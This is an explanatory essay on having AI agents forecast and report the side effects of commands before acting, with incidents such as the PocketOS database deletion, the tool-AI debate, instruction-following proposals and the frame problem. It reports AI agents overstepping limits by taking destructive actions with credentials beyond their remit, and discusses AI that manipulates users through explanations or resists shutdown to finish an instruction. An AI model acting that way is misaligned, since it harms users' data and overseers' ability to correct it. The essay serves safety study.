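# Asking an AI to Predict the Consequences of Each Command Before Acting

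## What does it mean to have an AI predict the consequences of a command before acting?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as write. It can run software, edit files, send email and call other companies' online services. People direct it with plain commands such as "free up space on the server". Pre-action assessment is a simple safety proposal for these agents. Before carrying out a command, the agent predicts the side effects of its action, explains them to the person who gave the command, and waits or changes its plan if the effects are unwelcome.

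The proposal responds to an old worry that an innocent request to a powerful AI can end badly. Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, compared such an AI to the genie in a bottle. People are bad at preventing these outcomes by spelling out the exceptions in advance. Designers who try to list everything a self-driving car should balance always leave something out, which is how a car ends up stalled in a San Francisco street because a plastic bag is blowing about in front of it. With pre-action assessment, someone only has to recognise a bad effect when they see it described. That is easier than thinking of every exception before giving the command, provided the description is correct and includes the bad effect.

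### The five steps

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and a user tells an agent to free some up. The largest item on the disk is a folder of old log files, which record who logged in and what they did. Deleting them is the obvious fix, but the company's auditors will ask for those records in three months, and the user has not thought of the audit.

1. **Interpret the command.** The agent works out which disk the user means, how much space is enough and whether anything is off limits. It settles on getting the disk from 95% full to below 80%.
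2. **Propose an action.** It finds 40 gigabytes of logs and drafts a command that would delete every log file older than 30 days. It does not run the command yet.
3. **Forecast the effects.** The disk drops to about 70% full and no running program stops. The files are gone for good, because no other copy exists, and the auditors will come looking for them.
4. **Report.** The agent tells the user that the deletion would destroy the only copy of last year's login records, which the coming audit will probably need. It leaves out the hundreds of trivial changes that any deletion makes to a disk.
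5. **Act, revise or stop.** If the user approves, the agent deletes the files. More likely the user objects, and the agent returns to step two with another idea, say compressing the logs and moving them to cheaper storage. That is a new action and needs its own forecast, since the cheaper storage may be open to people who should not read login records.

Step three is the hard one. The agent can read file sizes and dates from the disk, but there may be no record of an audit there.

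Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested something very close to this. They told agents that a database's disk was 95% full and added, "Reduce it now, whatever is taking the most room." With the databases in their default set-up, agents running on four small, freely downloadable models permanently destroyed protected records in 114 of 324 trials. In 53 of those, the audit log lost protected records; in the other 61, the only loss was a backup copy whose originals survived. The wording strongly encourages deletion, and the models were small enough to run on one laptop, so we can't infer from this rate how the best agents of late 2026 would behave. But the protected records had a field marking them as under legal hold, which any agent could have seen by looking at the data before deleting it.

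### What the terms cover

A *side effect* is a change that an action causes but that carrying out the command did not require. The lost login records are a side effect, since the agent could have freed the space some other way. An *unintended consequence* is a result that the person who gave the command neither foresaw nor planned for. The same event is often both, but not always. A user may know that compressing files will slow the server for ten minutes and not mind, so the slowdown is a side effect but not an unintended consequence. Or the freed space may let a stalled mail program restart and send a week of duplicate invoices. The user didn't foresee the invoices, but they aren't strictly a side effect, because they result from doing exactly what the user asked. The user would still want to know about them before the agent acts.

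The *forecast* is the AI's prediction of what would happen if it took a given action. The *report* is the part of the forecast that the AI chooses to tell the person, in words they can understand. *Approval* is the person's decision, after seeing the report, to let the action go ahead. Clicking "allow" on a line of code without a report gives permission, but it isn't approval in this sense.

To predict a command's consequences, an AI needs a *world model*, which is a program or learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. This can be a purpose-built simulator or just the language model's general knowledge of how computers behave. The prediction can be wrong because the AI is mistaken about the present state or about how the command will change it. Kaya and colleagues describe an example of the first mistake from February 2026, when a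 coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command to tear down infrastructure using an out-of-date record of what existed, and deleted the live production database and its automatic snapshots. The second mistake can happen because similar products behave differently. If an agent deletes a table inside a transaction and then cancels the transaction, PostgreSQL restores the table, but MySQL doesn't, because it commits the deletion immediately.

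### Three ways a command goes wrong

The agent may misunderstand the command, understand it but carry it out badly, or carry it out well but with effects that nobody considered.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give some idea of how common the first two are. They searched the logs of 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 of them. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes, written faulty code in 18% and got a command or tool call wrong in 3%. An episode could have more than one label. In the largest group, at 38%, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated outright, a label that doesn't match any single part of the three-way split. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse.

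This study has no separate category for effects nobody considered, and its method would tend to miss them because it records only what a developer noticed and complained about. For example, if an auditor cannot find logs three months later, the coding session contains no record of the problem.

A forecast does little by itself to catch a misunderstanding. An agent that has picked the wrong server will forecast, perhaps very accurately, what happens to the wrong server. Reporting the forecast to the user helps, because the user sees the name of the machine. In one misreading that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever. Telling the developer in one sentence what the agent was about to build would have exposed the mistake.

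Whether a forecast catches an execution error depends on what the agent bases it on. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly expanded $HOME, the shorthand for a user's home folder, and ran a delete command on that folder. An agent that forecasts from its intention will miss a mistake like this, because the intention was fine. It can catch the mistake only if it forecasts from the exact command, with the shorthand already filled in.

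The procedure is mainly meant to catch effects that nobody, including the AI, has considered yet, so the AI has to look for them. In the server example, the agent would have to ask who reads old logs, and then find the audit in a calendar or a record-keeping policy.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The fullest accounts come from the two businesses involved, neither of which is neutral. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The two accounts agree on the main facts.

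The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, a test copy of the software that customers never touch, it ran into mismatched login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a block of cloud storage. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a digital key. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave its holder full control of the Railway account. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's programming interface carried it out immediately, with no confirmation step and no way to undo it. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and by Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds.

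The deletion also erased the volume's backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and that Saturday customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Within four days Railway had recovered the recent data and changed its interface so that users can undo any deletion for 48 hours. The permanent loss was small only because Railway held other copies that the agent could not reach.

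Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes it as saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as understanding, since a language model will produce an apology to fit the conversation. The agent's answer is weak evidence about what went on inside the model, but it is a fairly good list of things to check before deleting a volume.

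A forecast good enough to prevent the deletion would have had to contain these facts:

- The volume holds the production database, even though the task concerns staging.
- The request takes effect immediately. Railway's own dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action, so an agent that knew only the dashboard would have got this wrong.
- The backups go with the volume. Crane found this in Railway's documentation afterwards.
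- The token works. Anyone who took it for a key to domain settings would have predicted a harmless refusal.

None of this requires much foresight. The AI could have read the backup rule, and it could presumably have checked what the volume held with a query or two.

The case also shows that the agent has to forecast the consequences of each risky action it comes up with during the work. Nobody told the agent to delete anything, so a single forecast made when it received its instructions would have described a routine job in a test environment and raised no alarm.

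Something also has to make the agent wait. The agent reportedly had instructions to leave production alone, but *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no technical barrier enforced them. "Ask me before you act" is the same sort of instruction. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes the case of a safety director at Meta whose agent deleted her emails without permission. She said the agent had lost her request to wait for approval when it condensed its conversation history.

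### Who judges the forecast

Proposals differ most in who, or what, decides whether the predicted effects are acceptable. In the simplest, the user decides. Railway's dashboard already works roughly this way for changes to a project. It collects them, shows what would differ, and applies them only when the user presses a button. Replit, another coding platform, announced a "planning-only" mode after its agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft's *Pattern 16A*, guidance for interface designers, recommends describing or previewing consequences as specifically as possible, and interrupting the user with a dialogue box only when the stakes are very high. A list of changes is less informative than a forecast, because it would show "delete volume" and the user would still have to work out that car rental firms would lose their bookings.

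Alternatively, the agent can judge for itself and ask the user when it is unsure. Wolchover describes a toy version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and collaborators, in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If it decides alone, it books the room. If it asks first, Harriet can decline when the booking is worth less than 0 to her. If every value in the range is equally likely, she accepts 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18. This assumes that Harriet knows what the room is worth to her and that answering doesn't inconvenience her. It also assumes that the robot recognizes its own uncertainty, whereas the PocketOS agent acted on a guess.

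A separate program can also check the agent's actions before they are executed. If it uses a world model's forecast to warn the agent or block an action, it is a *predictive guardrail*. Cruder checkers compare the action with written rules and predict nothing. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule against permanent deletion that covers emptying a log file and removing files "whatever the target". That rule would have saved the audit logs, but it would also hold up every harmless clean-up. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that deleted tables from production systems, but the deletions were harmless because these were scratch tables the developers had just made and meant to rebuild. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives an invented example of a harmful deletion, in which an agent short of disk space misreads the name of a backup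 folder called "active" and empties it. The command is valid and fully authorised, but it destroys the database's only current restore points. A checker needs facts about the target to tell these cases apart, because the wording of the command is not enough.

An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world compared with a *baseline*, such as what would have happened had the AI done nothing. The score counts as a penalty against the AI's objective, so no judge has to read a report. On the server, the agent would lean towards the way of freeing space that changes the least, and it might keep the logs without knowing about the audit. But if the formula only counts deleted files, deleting a thousand files of evidence gets the same score as deleting a thousand junk files, so the agent might still delete the logs.

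## Who has proposed it, and what exactly did they propose?

In the best-known early version of the idea, the AI works out a plan, shows a person what the plan would lead to, and leaves the person to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this *tool AI* and argued for it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Later proposals let the AI act, but only after some kind of check.

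### Tool AI

Karnofsky took Google Maps as his model. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum user's repost of part of his critique, describes how the program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another.

He then compared two designs for a far more capable AI. Both first use a fixed body of data D to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. In the earlier server example, P might be free disk space. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. To switch between the designs, the programmer only has to replace one instruction.

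Karnofsky had sketched this as a short program in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. It runs like this:

1. Build a scoring rule from what the user asked for.
2. For every possible action, predict the outcome from the data and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, broken into its parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

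This is pre-action assessment, except that a human takes the last step. The report would also give the user more information than a yes-or-no question, because it would include the next-best options. Someone who saw "compress the logs" listed just below "delete the logs" might well choose to compress them, even without having thought of the audit.

Karnofsky based his case for the safety of this design on motive. A program trying to maximise something in the world has a reason to mislead the user if that would help, whereas Google Maps does not. Neither of the tool's two steps tells it to bring about any outcome, so he saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. He accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank a bad answer first.

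The design needs a gap between choosing an action and taking it. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always has one. Today's agents have one for single commands, because the model writes each command as a message to a tool and other software runs it, so a developer can add a pause in between. The gap is less useful over a long job, where the agent, like the one at PocketOS, chooses each step based on the results of the previous one.

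Some of Karnofsky's critics objected that a tool would have to collect data to make good predictions, and that collecting data is itself an action with consequences. Karnofsky answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed. If it needed more, it could say so and explain why, and people could stop reviewing kinds of request that had proved harmless. That is a sensible answer, but it limits what the tool can predict. A tool with no access to the company calendar can't discover the audit. At best it can suggest that somebody check whether anyone needs the logs.

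### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, thought the proposal sounded safe mainly because it was described in English. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he identified four parts of Karnofsky's program that nobody had explained how to build: the part that understands what the user wants, the world model, the planner, and the part that explains the plan. An agent also needs the first three, so leaving out the final "execute" step removes less of the difficulty than it seems to.

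The planner can't loop over every possible action because there are far too many. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can calculate exactly what each move does. Even so, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. In an open-ended problem, the AI will return a plan that scores well, as the user asked, but it will also be one that the search method happens to find easily, and the user doesn't know which plans those are.

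He had more trouble with the explanation. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, an AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein would fold as predicted. A user reading such a report would see the action and the predicted outcome, but would have to trust that one leads to the other.

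An obvious fix is to tell the AI to make its plans understandable, but this requires a standard for a good explanation, and Yudkowsky considered several. If the standard is that the user's beliefs about the consequences should match what actually happens, an explanation can meet it by causing what it describes. He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the standard is a good final outcome, whatever the user believes, the AI may say something false when that leads the user to do the right thing. If the standard is how happy the user ends up, the AI has a reason to talk the user into taking drugs.

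These examples are about a system that searches possible explanations for the one with the best score. Karnofsky had said explicitly that his tool wouldn't do this. Its second step was meant to be a display routine, like the code that draws a blue line on a map. So the disagreement is over whether a display routine is enough. It is enough for a driving route, because the driver can see that the line crosses a bridge they hate, but not for a plan with a million parts, because something has to choose which twenty to mention and needs a standard for choosing them.

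The two continued the argument in the comments, where Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software often represents the world in ways its users couldn't follow, and that programmers regularly build usable displays for it. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to prove much. He suggested a better comparison was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. That entry blended 107 algorithms, and its predictions would be very hard to explain.

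I think Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about explanations, but it matters less for the commands people give agents today. "This deletes the only copy of last year's login records" fully explains a bad plan, and a user can check it in a minute. His worry still applies in one way, because a language model writes these reports and its training rewarded it for answers that people liked, so it may favor those over accurate ones.

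### Why companies built agents anyway

The other common objection to tool AI is that people would rather have an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues on economic grounds that people want to reach their destination without driving, not to get directions from Google Maps.

Branwen's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only one part of it gets faster. If waiting for a human takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can't make decisions more than twice as fast. As the AI gets faster, the human accounts for more of the remaining delay. The same reasoning applies to an office agent, which would spend an hour and forty minutes waiting if it ran 200 commands and waited 30 seconds for approval of each.

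The human may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, human players at first improved on the machine's choices. Branwen reports that by around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as silly as clicking on the wrong move. Branwen expected people to check a tool's answers less as they came to trust it, and also passed on a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary might leave out the drawback that mattered.

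Branwen also argued that agents will end up more intelligent as well as more convenient. An AI that can choose which data to look at, or which experiment to run next, learns more from the same effort than one that has to take whatever data it gets. Likewise, an agent that can query the disk before proposing a deletion will make a better forecast than a tool working from last week's inventory.

Branwen was right about the commercial question. The leading AI companies now sell agents, and customers give those agents passwords. But it doesn't follow that an agent should never stop. Most of those 200 commands will be things like listing the files in a folder, where pausing gains nothing. Pausing before the two or three that destroy something takes a minute or so, and it keeps most of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool when it matters.

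### Would an intelligent machine notice by itself?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York, called the frightening scenarios about AI logically incoherent in a 2014 conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In a standard scenario, programmers tell a superintelligent AI to make people happy, and it concludes that the best method is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. It carries on even when people scream in protest.

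Loosemore argued that such a machine must hold two contradictory beliefs. It knows that AI reasoning, including its own, sometimes goes wrong because of design faults, but it also treats whatever its reasoning produces as certainly correct, a belief he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely spot the contradiction, especially when the plan for human happiness clashed with everything people had ever written about happiness and with the objections of nearly everyone alive. In the version he posted online, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicted that the machine would probably rewrite itself to remove the fault, and would probably end up safer.

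If this were right, an intelligent AI would assess its actions before taking them, even if no one had designed it to. It would forecast the protests, infer that it had misunderstood something, and stop.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, answered an earlier form of the argument in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they did, but denied that this would make it obey. The AI picks whichever action scores best by its goal, and uses forecasts only to work out what each action would lead to. If the score depends only on dopamine, a world where people protest before being put on a drip scores the same as one where they volunteer, so even a perfect prediction of the protests would not change the AI's choice.

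Bensinger argued that programmers can't just make "do what we mean" the goal, because they have to write it into the first, crude version of the AI, which isn't yet clever enough to understand what they mean. By the time it is, it is already working towards whatever they actually wrote. A superintelligence could tell them how to fix the mistake, but it would arrive too late and would have no reason to help.

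A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of Loosemore's paper, explained more neatly where the argument fails. Even an AI that is humble about its beliefs won't conclude that its goal is mistaken, because it uses that goal to decide whether something is a mistake.

When critics pressed him, Loosemore said that any competent designer would build in a goal of checking with humans first, and that an AI that acted drastically before checking was just badly made. This argument is better than his original one, but it relies for safety on a rule that a programmer added, where the original relied on the machine's own good sense.

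Another question is when the AI should check. One critic argued that an AI that asks about everything will ask whether it may move a robot arm half a degree, while an AI that acts first and watches for complaints may do something irreversible. The remaining option is for the AI to work out which actions are serious, and the critic doubted that anyone could get this right reliably. Loosemore thought the AI could judge this as people do, by drawing on a large body of background knowledge that nobody could write down as a rule.

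Language models have changed the dispute in Loosemore's favour on one point. Bensinger thought that getting a machine to understand what people mean might be as hard as giving it good values, but current models learned to understand this fairly well from reading. Bensinger's main point still holds, and PocketOS is a mild example of it. When Crane asked, the agent could list the checks it should have made before deleting the volume, but nothing in the set-up had made it use that knowledge in time. So somebody has to require the forecast, and preferably somebody other than the AI should judge it.

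### "Do what I mean and check"

In 2024, the alignment researcher Seth Herd made a proposal centred on checking. He expected the builders of the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work) to try to make it follow instructions, a more modest goal than giving it human values. He called the careful form of instruction-following "do what I mean and check".

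The AI in this proposal has one overriding goal, which is to do what the person in charge tells it to do, in the sense the person intended. It doesn't try to work out what would be good for that person and then provide it. Herd explained the difference by describing a very good employee:

- Asked to prepare a set of reports for the first time, the employee repeats back which reports, where the figures will come from and when they'll be ready.
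- Told to raise sales of one product, they don't do it by taking customers from the company's other product.
- They may be quite sure that the boss needs a holiday, but they don't clear the boss's diary without asking.
- Told to set up a European division, they bring the boss several plans before committing to any of them, because each plan has different knock-on effects and closes off different options.

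The first of these catches a misunderstanding and needs only a one-line restatement of the task. The last needs a forecast, because the employee has to know how the plans differ in effects the boss never mentioned. Herd's phrase covers both kinds of check, though most of the difficulty in pre-action assessment is in the forecasting.

Herd thought this would be easier than teaching an AI human values, for several reasons. Nobody has to define those values precisely, or settle what humanity should want in a thousand years, before switching the machine on, because people can decide as they go. An AI that follows instructions will also stop or explain its plans when told to, so its makers can find mistakes and correct them with its help. Language models were also already good at working out what people mean by their instructions. Herd estimated their accuracy at better than 90% in 2024, and thought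 that internal reviews, in which the system checks its own plan before any major action, would help with the rest without taking up anyone's time.

He acknowledged that the scheme depends on AI improving slowly enough, over months or years, for people to ask questions and act on the answers. He also acknowledged that it fails if the AI is already deceiving its makers, because the instruction to be honest would then have no effect, and that it leaves the people in charge free to give terrible instructions.

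In 2025 Herd reviewed the problems again and was less optimistic, though he still thought instruction-following was easier than the alternatives. One problem is that an AI that cares above all about completing its latest instruction has a reason to avoid being stopped, since stopping would leave the instruction unfinished. It would have the same reason to avoid checking first when the answer might be "no". Herd suggested ranking the AI's priorities so that shutting down when told to comes first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the current instruction third. He admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack but thought developers might well try it.

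He also returned to forecasting, writing that having an AGI predict the likely outcomes of major requests before carrying them out would not be foolproof, and would be useful in proportion to how well the AGI could predict. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI foresees 80% of the harmful side effects of its actions and mentions 80% of those, and that the user objects to 80% of the ones mentioned. The procedure then prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the harmful side effects, or about half. If the AI foresees only 40%, the procedure prevents about a quarter, and a more attentive user can't raise that share much.

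This offers some comfort to people who worry about very powerful AI, because an AI able to do more damage would probably also be better at predicting it. But an AI can become more capable of damage without getting better at predicting it. The PocketOS agent could delete a company's database with one request, and it didn't find out what was on the volume.

### OpenAI's rule on side effects

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI added the idea to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It had released an agent that could act on the web for its users, and the update included two new principles for agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the second, "Control and communicate side effects", as minimising and disclosing irreversible actions, preferring reversible approaches and keeping disruption to a minimum.

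The fuller text is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October. The section has "root" authority, which means that neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override it. It tells the model to fit its actions narrowly to the objective, and to avoid bad surprises, which OpenAI defines as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to allow. It then gives examples of side effects:

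- spending money, for instance on tickets
- sending emails
- deleting files on the user's computer
- changing documents elsewhere
- making web requests that contain sensitive data
- giving someone or something wider access to systems or data
- handing work to another agent, which may cause side effects of its own
- generating text at all, since this uses the user's time and money

OpenAI uses the term loosely here, since buying a ticket counts even if the user asked for one. The list is an inventory of the ways a language model can affect anything outside the conversation. It is useful because a model can tell that it is about to delete a file without forecasting anything, and can take that as its cue to start forecasting.

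Much of the section is about making mistakes less harmful and easier to undo. The model should favour methods that are easy to reverse and cause the least disruption to the user and others. A change the model can undo itself is better than one the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, the model should consider backing up the current state, doing a dry run, and keeping a clear record of what it did and how to reverse it. In a dry run, the software lists the changes it would make without making them. When available, a dry run is better than a prediction, because the software works out the result from the real command and files.

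OpenAI illustrates the rule with a request to clean up an inbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting six months of old promotional emails. In the good response, the model first warns that both steps could be hard to undo if it makes a mistake, then offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. In the bad response, the model cheerfully agrees and starts deleting.

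The forecast in the good response doesn't specify what the user might lose, such as a voucher or the only record of an order. It doesn't need to, because the user can still get the voucher back if the model archives the emails. Choosing a reversible action protects the user from effects that nobody foresaw, which no report can do. But many actions have no reversible form, such as sending an email to a customer. In another of the section's examples, a web page prompts the model to check a tax credit by putting the user's social security number into a web address. The right response there is not to make the request.

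Under the companion principle, the model and the user should agree before the work starts on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. For a business trip to London, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and waits for the user's approval before booking anything. OpenAI doesn't want the model to ask about every trivial step, partly because users would get into the habit of confirming everything. But it does want the model to ask before any step with serious consequences if the instruction looks like a mistake, such as a missing "not", or may have come from a malicious web page.

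This is less than the full procedure, because the section doesn't require the model to predict the effects of each action and report them before acting. Where the user's preferences remain unclear, the model may make reasonable assumptions and proceed, provided it avoids significant risks that the user hasn't approved. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance as a set of considerations for the model to balance against other aims, including finishing the task quickly. The model therefore has some room to skip the warning when speed matters.

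OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes for those versions mostly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and being clear about what the model can do. They mention no change to the side-effects section, though both also refer to unspecified minor edits.

How well the models follow the rule is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the Spec, which it tries to keep up to three months ahead of their behaviour. In March 2026 it published a set of tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI believes the results show real improvement from one model to the next, but slightly exaggerate it because older models were marked against newer rules. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as much of the Spec as possible, so we can't use them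 to estimate how often an agent skips the check halfway through a long job.

At least one agent did something the principle was supposed to prevent. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, ten months after OpenAI adopted the principle. It mistakenly ran a delete command on a user's home folder, and a dry run would have printed the folder's name.

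## Which of an action's countless consequences should the AI report?

The AI has to leave nearly every consequence of an action out of its report. *Low impact*, an article Yudkowsky created for the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, points out that twitching a thumb moves atoms whose gravity will eventually pull, very slightly, on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Deleting a log file does the same, and it also changes the folder's timestamp, lets the nightly virus scan finish sooner and destroys the only record of who logged in last March. The user wants to hear about the login record. The AI has to find that effect without first going through all the others, because they are endless.

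An action doesn't have a fixed number of effects. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed this by inventing the "fridgeon". Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon when Fodor's fridge is on, and none is when it's off, so switching off the fridge changes every particle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that Fodor was attacking the common-sense idea that most actions leave most things unchanged. That idea holds only if we have already decided which properties are worth counting.

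### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early AI researchers, named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could prove in advance that a plan would work. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. The proof failed until they assumed that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because their other rules allowed the telephone to vanish in the meantime.

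The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the program can conclude only that the object is in the garden, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

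Adding that rule fixes the example. Logicians call such a rule a frame axiom, and a program needs one for almost every pairing of an action with a property. M kinds of action and N properties require nearly M × N axioms, so a modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000, nearly all stating something obvious.

A shorter solution is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is some reason to think it does. This assumption has exceptions that nobody thought of in advance (moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour), so a new fact must be able to cancel an old conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow this, so researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics that do. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) considered the original problem essentially solved.

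This lets a program ignore most of the world, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. The PocketOS agent made much the same assumption when it guessed that deleting a volume would affect only the test environment.

### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), gave the frame problem a wider meaning and illustrated it with a story about three robots.

The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but it hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

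The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling the same wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

So the designers build R2D1, which can also label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant. It is still adding new ones to its list of these when the bomb goes off again.

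R1D1 uses the most naive form of pre-action assessment, forecasting everything before it acts. R2D1 adds a filter at the end, which doesn't help because it must still derive each implication before rejecting it. It does all of R1D1's work and the labelling as well. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's similar complaint about logic that if you add axioms about relevance, the system still derives all the unwanted conclusions, plus statements about their irrelevance. Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

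Better forecasting wouldn't have saved R1D1 either. Dennett imagines giving it perfect probabilities for all the effects it could detect, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to recognize that the last number is the one to worry about. Ranking the effects by probability wouldn't help, since the absence of elephants would rank above the bomb staying on the wagon.

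The story doesn't prove that the problem is insoluble, though Dennett thought it might be insoluble in the form researchers then gave it. People make a midnight snack without stopping to consider whether mayonnaise dissolves knives. Dennett suspected that they rely less on good planning than on remembering stories of other people's mistakes and checking often as they go. They also miss some consequences, such as a piano getting stuck halfway up the stairs.

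Dennett's story also isn't evidence about today's AI, because his robots are fictional and reason by writing out one deduction after another, which isn't how a language model produces an answer. A current model given the wagon, the battery and the bomb will mention the bomb at once without going through the colour of the walls, though the story was probably in its training data. McCarthy made a related complaint at the time. Dennett had written that a walking encyclopedia would walk off a cliff despite its knowledge of gravity, and McCarthy answered that an encyclopedia doesn't do anything until somebody adds a mechanism for reasoning from the facts in it. He wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow puzzle in logic and liked a colleague's term, the "prediction problem", for the wider one.

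The story is a poor match for an agent clearing a disk in two ways. The bomb leaves the robots very little time, whereas an agent can usually spend a few minutes looking around. It is also obvious what matters to a robot whose only job is to survive, but an agent writing a report has to work out what matters to somebody else, and that changes with the job. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Similarly, a log file's age hardly matters to someone who needs space, but it matters a lot to an auditor.

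In the 1970s Minsky and others tried to handle this by giving programs a set of stereotyped situations, each with its own list of things to look out for. An agent's list for deleting files might include checking for backups and for programs that have the files open. OpenAI's list of side effects, which includes spending money and sending emails, provides some of the same help. Such lists take little effort and catch many problems. Dennett objected that programs relying on them did well in the situations their designers had expected but badly in others, until a designer added the missing case.

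### Why relevance depends on values

Even an AI that could instantly search all of an action's effects would need a way to tell the bad ones from the rest. Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that only the user's own values would suffice.

Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. It can't take instructions in English, so a man in a wheelchair who wants to get his elderly mother out of a burning building gives it her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He tries again with an added rule against explosions, and she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

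The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A command names one feature of the outcome, in this case the mother's distance from the building.
2. Many courses of events have that feature, and they differ in other ways that the user cares about.
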